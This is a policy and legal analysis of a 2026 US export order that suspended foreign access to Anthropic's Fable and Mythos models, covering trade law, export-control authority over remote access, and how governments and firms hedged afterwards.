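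Comparing Fable with other models is harder because the result depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026) describes two approaches in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough by itself to justify a restriction, because nobody can take it back once it has spread.

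If other models could do everything that Fable's jailbreak allowed, the order is hard to defend under either approach. It would have achieved little under the first, and it should have covered those models too under the second. This objection fails if Mythos 5 was well ahead of the other models, as officials maintained. To decide, a tribunal would need test results for all the leading models against one standard, and the Commerce Department has not published such results. Hoefer points out that the department's testing centre, CAISI, can already assess such abilities, but that no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

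### National security and Russia's transit restrictions

Countries have much more freedom when they cite security than when they cite health. GATT Article XXI allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials, notes that no panel had interpreted this article before a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

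In 2016, Russia began restricting road and rail shipments from Ukraine through Russian territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia cited Article XXI and argued that the panel could not review its decision.

In April 2019 the panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. The conflict that began in 2014 clearly qualified. The panel left Russia to judge what was necessary, subject only to a duty of good faith (Mayer Brown, 2019). A country may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. Its measures must also meet the ruling's "minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning that they must not be implausible as a way of protecting the interest it has named (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). The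 panel expected a fuller explanation from a country whose emergency was further removed from armed conflict. Russia won despite saying little, because its conflict with Ukraine was obvious.

That is a low standard. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an academic study of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives behind the restrictions and casts doubt on whether Russia applied them in good faith. A restriction with mixed motives can pass if the security purpose is believable, even if the country would not have imposed it without the economic benefit.

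The United States, a third party in the case, opposed even this much review. It argued that each country judges its own security and that a panel can only note that a country has cited the exception. The argument has some force, because trade lawyers in Geneva do not see classified intelligence and are not held responsible if an attack happens. The objection is that a country could then use the exception to justify anything. In 2022 WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had justified on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members.

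The June order would probably pass the plausibility test. A model that finds flaws in software would help a foreign intelligence service, and cutting off foreigners makes it harder for one to use the model. The order's breadth would hardly matter, because the United States would judge for itself what was necessary.

Showing an emergency would be harder, since the 2019 panel did not think political or economic differences between countries were enough. The United States might avoid this problem by relying on the part of the exception that covers supplies for a foreign military, which does not require an emergency. The most important missing fact is what officials knew about Chinese access to Mythos. Without it, a panel could say only that the fear was believable. The order could therefore pass the test that Russia passed even if it failed the one that Brazil failed.

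### Security as a reason to refuse access

Competition law deals with companies that control something others want to use. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice considered a security justification in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. The Italian company Enel X asked Google in 2018 to make Enel X's app for finding and booking electric car charging points work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to build a template, a standard design that lets apps of one type run safely in a car. Google Maps competed with Enel X's app to some extent. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million, and an Italian court asked the EU court how to apply the law.

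The court held that a dominant company which has opened its platform to others may break the law by refusing access, even if the excluded app is viable without the platform. Google could justify its refusal by proving that access would have endangered the platform's security or integrity, or that it was technically impossible for other reasons. If the only obstacle was the lack of a template, Google had to build one within a reasonable time, and could charge a suitable fee. The test therefore depended on whether safe access was possible and how long it would take to arrange, rather than on whether Google was sincerely worried about security.

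This law does not apply to the Commerce Department's order, because it governs companies' own conduct and Anthropic was obeying the government. It could more easily apply to Fable's hidden limits on AI research, which Anthropic chose. The company would have to show that the restricted requests were dangerous and that it had no safer way to allow them, perhaps by vetting researchers. Anthropic announced visible limits within two days, which suggests it did not need to hide them. But an authority would first have to prove that Anthropic was dominant, which seems doubtful while OpenAI and Google sell strong models. The missing facts are Anthropic's share of a properly defined market and its evidence that outside researchers posed a risk.

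The court's reasoning is also useful for assessing the government's conduct. Anthropic's new classifier resembles Google's missing template, since it was needed to make access safe. Anthropic built it in about two weeks and Fable returned soon afterwards, so the delay looks reasonable. ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 is harder to explain this way, unless its negotiations over terms involved real security work.

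### The American rule against contrived reasons

The leading American case on false official reasons also involved the Commerce Department. In 2018 its secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents feared the question would frighten immigrant households out of replying.

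The Supreme Court decided the case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, in June 2019. It accepted that Ross could reasonably have chosen to ask the question given the evidence he had. It confirmed that judges may not overturn a decision merely because officials had political motives besides the reason they gave. But the documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his term. His staff had looked for another agency to request it, and the Justice Department made the request only after the Commerce Department approached it. The court held, by five votes to four, that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. The administration then dropped the question.

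The ruling allows mixed motives but not an invented reason. Proving that a reason was invented can require evidence that is not public. Ross's public announcement did not disclose that his department had solicited the request. That came to light through internal documents in the lawsuit.

Reports conflict on whether Amazon volunteered its warning. If officials had already decided to restrict Anthropic and then looked for a company to complain, the June restriction would resemble the census case. Officials also gave different reasons for it. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while Sacks wrote about a jailbreak. These reasons are compatible, because a jailbreak makes a model more useful to a foreign spy, but a judge would want an analysis of the military risk that officials completed before sending the letter. There is reason to ask these questions, but the public evidence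 does not show that the government invented its reason.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked for much of the missing information. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their twelve questions. The members asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of those who took part. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the department had judged other models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard.

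If a customer sued over the order, the court might never reach these questions. The census ruling rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies in court, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from that law's judicial review provisions. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on AI and export controls, also expects courts to uphold agency decisions of this kind. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

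### The legal grounds of the June letter

According to Just Security, BIS has typically used is-informed letters to require a licence for one company's sales to specific customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often follow. The June letter instead covered every foreign person in the world.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

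Neither legal ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence regulation is better suited to a quick letter, but it concerns a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it odd to apply the regulation to all foreigners. The section on emerging technologies has no such list, so it could support a worldwide order. But the House members wrote that it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology to control. If they read the law correctly, the department appears to have skipped at least part of that process, since BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later testified that no interagency review took place.

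The government has a reasonable answer. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they are meant to control. On this view, officials who fear a dangerous transfer should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. A worldwide order may also be the only way to keep a model from a particular country if that country's agents can use resellers elsewhere. American agencies alleged in September that Chinese AI companies had used such resellers to distil American models. However, this argument supports a broad order better than it supports skipping the process Congress required.

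### Whether remote use is an export

Even a properly issued letter can cover only an export or one of the related transfers named in the law. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the BIS website. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that foreign users could run a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Fable's ordinary customers appear to meet these conditions, because they receive only answers.

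The Harvard Law Review essay reaches the same conclusion about foreigners inside the United States. An export to them requires a "release", and BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release. The government might reply that access amounts to a release because a rival could distil the model from enough of its answers.

The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a controlled release just because the model could be distilled.

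Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, so a model's answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. That theory covers dangerous answers but not, for example, a summary of a contract. To justify banning all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers. The letter also named the models rather than their answers, and did not say which controlled items those answers would help anyone develop.

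The government's authority is strongest over Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the model weights, and weakest over ordinary customers. A judge could therefore uphold the order for those employees and strike it down for the millions of customers affected by the shutdown.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had tried to fill this gap in January with the Remote Access Security Act. Its members were mainly concerned with computer chips, since Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips were renting time on them in other countries. In the debate, recorded in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the bill's purpose as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, records a vote of 369 to 22. The bill then went to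 the Senate's banking committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to export control law as a category separate from exports and other transfers. It would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

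Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power, but that evidence is not conclusive. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, supported the critics' reading when he told the House that export controls did not apply to remote access. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. A judge would also give limited weight to one chamber's 2026 view of a law passed in 2018.

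If the bill became law, the department could defend a similar order much more easily, though it would still have to show that a running model is a controlled item. The bill would also require the department to tell congressional committees what danger any planned regulations would address and how. That requirement applies to regulations, so a letter to a single company might not be covered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a more cautious approach to remote use in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It controls the shipment of the chips without declaring that renting them is an export. Lawyers at Wiley conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old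 position on remote use but does not entirely overturn it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the same rule formally removed the published control category for AI model weights, which the Trump administration had abandoned in 2025. Yet BIS claimed, at least in June, that it could control access to a whole model by letter.

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit raised this question, but the courts may not settle it because the government lifted the controls a week after the company sued. In an earlier dispute over licences to export defence goods, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal because the State Department had stopped refusing a company's applications, and it also cancelled the lower court's judgment. Judges sometimes hear a case after the government has backed down if the same thing could happen again, and Legion could argue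 that the government might easily send another letter imposing controls.

### Lawful and still coercive

A court can uphold a restriction as lawful even if it was coercive. Judges ask whether an official had a power and stayed within it, and governments may lawfully use many of their powers to pressure others. Russia won its case at the WTO although its restrictions hurt a country it was in conflict with. In the Pentagon dispute, an appeals court upheld one of the two designations against Anthropic, even though Hegseth had first demanded that the company change its contract terms by a deadline.

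Officials can also issue an unlawful order in good faith. Even if the Commerce Department had no power over remote use, its officials may have believed on 12 June that attackers were about to exploit Fable. They would have used the wrong law for a proper reason, and a ruling against them would not settle whether the danger was real.

Foreign customers also have different concerns from the judges. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, a letter like the one in June would have a stronger legal basis, but a British hospital would know no more about why it had lost its software. Clearer American authority may even be unwelcome to dependent states, because it would make the next cutoff harder to challenge.

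## Observed behaviour: what governments and firms did after cutoffs

A dependent state that cannot challenge a cutoff in court can still hedge against the next one by keeping alternatives ready. Hedging costs money, so it is a better guide than speeches to how worried governments and firms are.

### Three American precedents

For years, until May 2000, the US military deliberately made GPS, its satellite navigation system, less accurate for civilians so that enemies could not aim weapons with it. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. The military kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002, two years after the US stopped degrading GPS, and it began its first services in December 2016. The EU budgeted €3.4 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system for 2007 to 2013, about €7 billion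 for 2014 to 2020 and about €9 billion for 2021 to 2027.

Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel between satellite navigation and frontier AI. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own navigation system, and China built one too, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Fear of a cutoff does not explain all of Europe's spending, because Europe also wanted contracts for its aerospace industry. Europeans kept using GPS, and an ordinary phone now uses both GPS and Galileo.

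American satellite makers lost customers more directly. From March 1999, after an inquiry into companies that had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, US law treated commercial satellites as munitions. Manufacturers then needed the State Department's permission even to discuss many technical details with a foreign buyer. By a widely quoted estimate, their share of the world market fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets.

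The new rules probably caused only some of that fall, because demand for satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s and a few large orders can change a year's market shares. The European alternative was also not fully independent of American suppliers. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex settled charges over unlicensed exports of electronic parts, some of which had ended up in the satellites that were supposed to contain no American parts. The following year the United States moved most commercial satellites back under the Commerce Department's milder rules.

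In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only software with short, 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days with about 120 computers. The German firm Brokat sold banks a program that added strong encryption to exported American browsers, which had only weak encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

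The encryption case is a good guide to open-weight models, which people can copy at almost no cost, but a poorer guide to hosted models like Fable. A competent programmer could write strong encryption software from a published description, while building a competitor to Fable requires billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set general rules for foreign access to AI in January 2025, during its last days in office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It divided the world into three tiers:

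- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, received preferential access.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced a near-total ban.
- All other countries could import computing power only up to a cap, set at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, unless they or their companies obtained special terms.

The middle tier included many countries that considered themselves America's friends. Ten EU members were in the top tier and others, including Poland, were in the middle one, even though all belong to a single market. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, and Poland's government also protested.

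These governments mostly lobbied, and they had little time to do anything else because the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before its main requirements would have taken effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also saw pressure from American companies that wanted to sell abroad, so the allies' protests were probably not decisive on their own. Carnegie warned that repeal might only move the problems the rule was meant to solve.

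The United Arab Emirates, another middle-tier country, negotiated a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This is the opposite of hedging, because the Emirates gained better access by becoming more dependent. In its briefing *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected that new restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade and other negotiations. The Emirati agreement suggests how that leverage could work without any cutoff.

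### The G7 "trusted partners" talks

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the June cutoff. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said these partners could be countries or companies. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reported that the talks were exploratory and that nobody had agreed to anything.

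Two days later President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). At a lunch with the leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada said yes, though the lunch produced no binding outcome. Canada had gained access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*), and a quarrel could have put that access at risk.

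*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) lists the summit's formal commitments as sharing data and impartial evaluations, developing common standards for assessing models, and exchanging information through an existing group of cybersecurity experts. None of these commitments entitles a country to use a model.

Washington created a "trusted partner" programme, but for companies it chose. By mid-July the administration was deciding which firms could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing to join a programme that outsiders struggled to understand. In mid-October the government still had not published its framework for new models, and Conner (2026),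 in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report, mentions no promise of access to models. So the dinner conversation in Evian does not appear to have produced a general exemption for allies by early December. Foreign bodies that regained access did so one at a time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, regained it after three months.

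The United States also tried to reassure its customers. Promoting exports of American AI had been official policy since 2025, and Brookings argued that the June order had badly damaged that strategy. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

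### Sovereign AI programmes

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for models and data centres under their own control. The largest national programmes began before the cutoff, but many politicians and commentators later presented national programmes as a response to it. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, called the suspension a "kill switch" in *Dependence Day* and urged Europe to reduce its dependence.

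| Place | Programme | Began | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad; Falcon open-weight models | Early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
| India | Models in Indian languages, such as Sarvam, for health and education | 2024 | Foreign capital and chips |
| European Union | InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five very large data centres | February 2025 | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
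| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state company with over $100 billion in planned investment | May 2025 | American technology rules |

Woodward and Rogoyski compiled most of these details. They also cite an April 2026 index of national programmes, in which about 70% of the tracked projects had at least one foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country can spend heavily on sovereign AI and still be exposed to an American export order, much as Thales was with its satellite parts.

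Bitter cites several European programmes as evidence that the June cutoff sped up the move towards independence. One of them, France's PROQCIMA, is a quantum-computing project that began in 2024. The European Commission had also presented its plans to boost home-grown AI shortly before the cutoff, according to Newsday (2026). Showing that the cutoff changed policy would require evidence that budgets grew faster after 12 June than governments had planned. Macron promised additional money for French AI at Evian, but a promise at a press conference is weaker evidence than a budget.

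The cost and scale of AI infrastructure also limit what governments can do. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country with little existing capability cannot train a frontier model. It could run existing open-weight models on its own servers for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which would at least protect essential services. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment also expects Chinese models to serve as a backup for some uses. He adds that no other country has enough data centres or chip production to make Washington reconsider.

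Some governments hedged against losing access to Anthropic's models, but not against losing access to American models in general. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). That would protect Japan only if the US government's dispute was limited to Anthropic, and two weeks later the US government restricted OpenAI to some extent too.

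The International Criminal Court went further. In autumn 2025, a few months after its chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email, it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. American sanctions gave the court a particularly good reason to leave. Switching was also easier for the court than for an organisation that relies on frontier AI, because a German word processor can do nearly everything Microsoft's can, and the court needed it for fewer than 2,000 workstations.

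### Did developers switch to Chinese models?

The best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Its token counts show each supplier's weekly share of the traffic. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used these counts to argue that Anthropic lost share to the Chinese company Z.ai during the suspension. Within days of the cutoff, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that costs about a tenth as much as Fable 5.

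| Week in June 2026 | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic | Z.ai | Five Chinese suppliers, including Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The last column adds up the shares of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. Their combined share was about two-thirds of the traffic before the cutoff and slightly less at the end of the month. Z.ai's share rose mostly as other Chinese suppliers' shares fell, so these figures do not show a general move from American to Chinese models.

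They also make Z.ai's rise look sharper than it was. The same analysis reports that Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That was nearly 2% of all traffic.

The size of Anthropic's loss depends on the week it is measured from. The analysis measures from the week of 9 June, when Fable 5 had just come out and developers were trying it. Measured from the week before that, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. Google's share fell by 3.2 points over the same period, although nobody had restricted its models. OpenAI's share rose by 1.1 points, so developers were not abandoning American suppliers as a group.

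Daily figures suggest that Z.ai's traffic surged mainly because it launched a new model, since there was no immediate rise when developers lost Fable. Traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June and 36 billion on Sunday, and reached only 50 billion on Monday, the first working day without Fable. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when by this account Z.ai announced the new model, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. (Other reports date the launch to the weekend or Monday.) A cheap and capable new model would probably have attracted developers without the cutoff, though the cutoff may have made more of them willing to try it.

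Chinese models had started gaining share on OpenRouter months before the cutoff. Tunguz (2025) found that open-source models of all origins had a fairly stable 22–25% of traffic in the year to December 2025, apart from a brief rise to 35%. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese models began to grow in March 2026 from a small fraction of traffic to more than half. Gordon reports that the four most-used models were all Chinese in the week before the cutoff. By late July, Forkast put Chinese models at 46.4% of traffic and American ones at 35.7%. The June and July counts appear to cover different sets of suppliers, so the July figure does not show that Chinese models had declined.

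Price is the most likely cause of the earlier growth. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. The same spending therefore buys about 14 times as many tokens from DeepSeek, so Chinese companies look much larger when measured by share of traffic than by share of spending. Some models also use more tokens for the same task. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens for a task that GPT-5.5 completes with 16,000.

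OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they use a service designed to make switching easy, whereas a bank may have spent months getting one model approved. Data on company spending would be more useful. Forkast reports that DeepSeek became the top trending software supplier on an index from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. But a "trending" supplier may be growing fast from a small base, and DeepSeek was already popular before June.

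### What the vendors claimed

Companies that compete with American developers described the cutoff as a turning point. Z.ai wrote that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and its shares rose more than 30% in a day. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its new Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. These companies may be right, but they all had a commercial interest in making these claims.

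*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the Z.ai and Sakana releases, and an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published the same week, as responses to the cutoff. The marketing may have been a response, but the models can hardly have been, since nobody develops one from scratch in a few days. The paper also mentions national models in Singapore and the Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen, but both countries had chosen Qwen by 2025.

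The French company Mistral had for some time marketed its products as a way to reduce dependence on the United States. In May its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French legislators that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state", according to Fortune (2026). *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that Mistral's annual revenue had reached $400 million by January, 20 times the level a year earlier. Even a doubling of its customer count after June would therefore be weak evidence that the cutoffs had an effect, because Mistral was already growing faster than that. OpenRouter's figures would also miss much of its business, since it installs private systems for customers such as HSBC and TotalEnergies.

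More convincing evidence that firms value Chinese models came in July, when reports suggested that Washington might restrict those too. The Little Tech Association, an American lobby group, wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking it to preserve access to foreign open models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. Companies seldom lobby to protect a product they don't plan to use, though Nvidia also profits from selling the chips that run open models.

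### Customers who stayed

Anthropic's sales continued to grow after the suspension. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) describes rapid growth in the accounts the company published in October before selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed that growth slowed in the third quarter, which began the day Fable returned. Lost trust could be one reason, but Anthropic had also limited weekly use of Fable and changed how it charged for the model, and such fast growth is hard to sustain in any case. Total sales can also rise while some foreign customers leave.

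Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed government action among the risks to its business. This is weak evidence of actual losses, because companies selling shares list as many risks as they can to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Foreign institutions also kept working with American firms and agencies. Anthropic went ahead with the expansion of Mythos access abroad that it had announced before the cutoff, and the EU's cybersecurity agency accepted the model when it finally became available. Although Downing Street had been refused an exemption in June, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, less than six weeks after the cutoff.

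That assessment also helps explain why customers stayed. The testers asked each model to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A security team that replaced Mythos with the best open model would have lost a great deal of capability. The loss would have been much smaller for people who only needed help with ordinary programming, so most of the switching was probably among them.

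The June cutoff was also a mild test of customers' loyalty. Fable had been public for only three days, so few companies had built anything important on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Customers might behave differently if they lost a model they had relied on for a year.

### China's draft export controls

A customer who moves to a Chinese supplier becomes subject to China's controls instead. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The ministry said its aims included preventing misuse, and that most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes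 effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

Washington's June order stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers. China's draft would do almost the reverse, leaving remote use unrestricted but controlling transfers of the model itself. Transfer controls matter to dependent states because their main protection against an American cutoff is running a Chinese model on their own servers. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source releases, so the main risk is to the supply of future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of open models, and computers to run them, rather than count on downloading the models later.

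China published its proposal as a draft, so foreign customers had more warning than Anthropic's customers had in June. But China's stated reason raises the same doubts. China may be worried about misuse, may want to keep its best technology from competitors, or may want something to bargain with in its dispute with the United States over chips.

### Why hedging reveals little about motive

A firm can decide whether to buy a backup for its AI supplier without knowing whether a cutoff would come from a sincere safety official, a vindictive politician or a bankruptcy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm sees a 5% chance each year of a cutoff that would cost it €10 million. A backup that prevented 80% of the loss would save it €400,000 a year on average. If the backup costs €200,000 a year, the firm should buy it.

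A firm's view of Washington's motive affects whether it should buy a backup only if it changes the firm's 5% estimate. A firm that thinks the June order was about one flaw, since repaired by Anthropic, might lower its estimate to 1%. The backup would then save only €80,000 a year, too little to justify buying it. A firm that thinks Washington wants leverage might keep its estimate at 5% or raise it. A firm that fully believes Washington is sincere might do the same if it expects every new model to be more dangerous than the last. An outsider who sees both of these firms buy a backup cannot tell which one suspects a pretext.

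The older cases fit this reasoning. The United States had an obvious military reason to degrade GPS, and Europe built Galileo anyway. Macron said at Evian that it was a "good thing" American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI the same day, which suggests he was hedging even though he accepted that the danger was real.

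A customer's choice of backup is slightly more informative. Japan's interest in OpenAI suggests it saw the problem as specific to Anthropic, while the court in The Hague wanted a supplier outside American control. Neither choice shows whether the customer would obey the next safety warning from Washington. A government could build its own data centres and still switch off a model as soon as American officials said it was dangerous.

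## Natural experiments: compliance after trust was damaged

A government that had caught Washington giving a false warning would probably be slower to act on its next warning. No published study appears to have tested this for AI restrictions. The best evidence comes from studies of vaccines and tornado warnings, which compared people who had more reason for distrust with people who had less.

The nearest AI research is about users' protests. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought the older model back within days after users complained. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X and found that complaints about losing the choice of model tended to accompany demands framed as users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and OpenAI had presented the change as an upgrade, not a safety measure. *When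 AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese users whose AI companions changed under new national rules. Some kept their companions, while others moved to a new service or tried to rebuild what they had lost. Neither study looked at how people responded to a later restriction.

### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired did not know this purpose. The Guardian revealed the scheme in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They now also claimed that vaccinators were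 spies, and the CIA's scheme gave them a real example.

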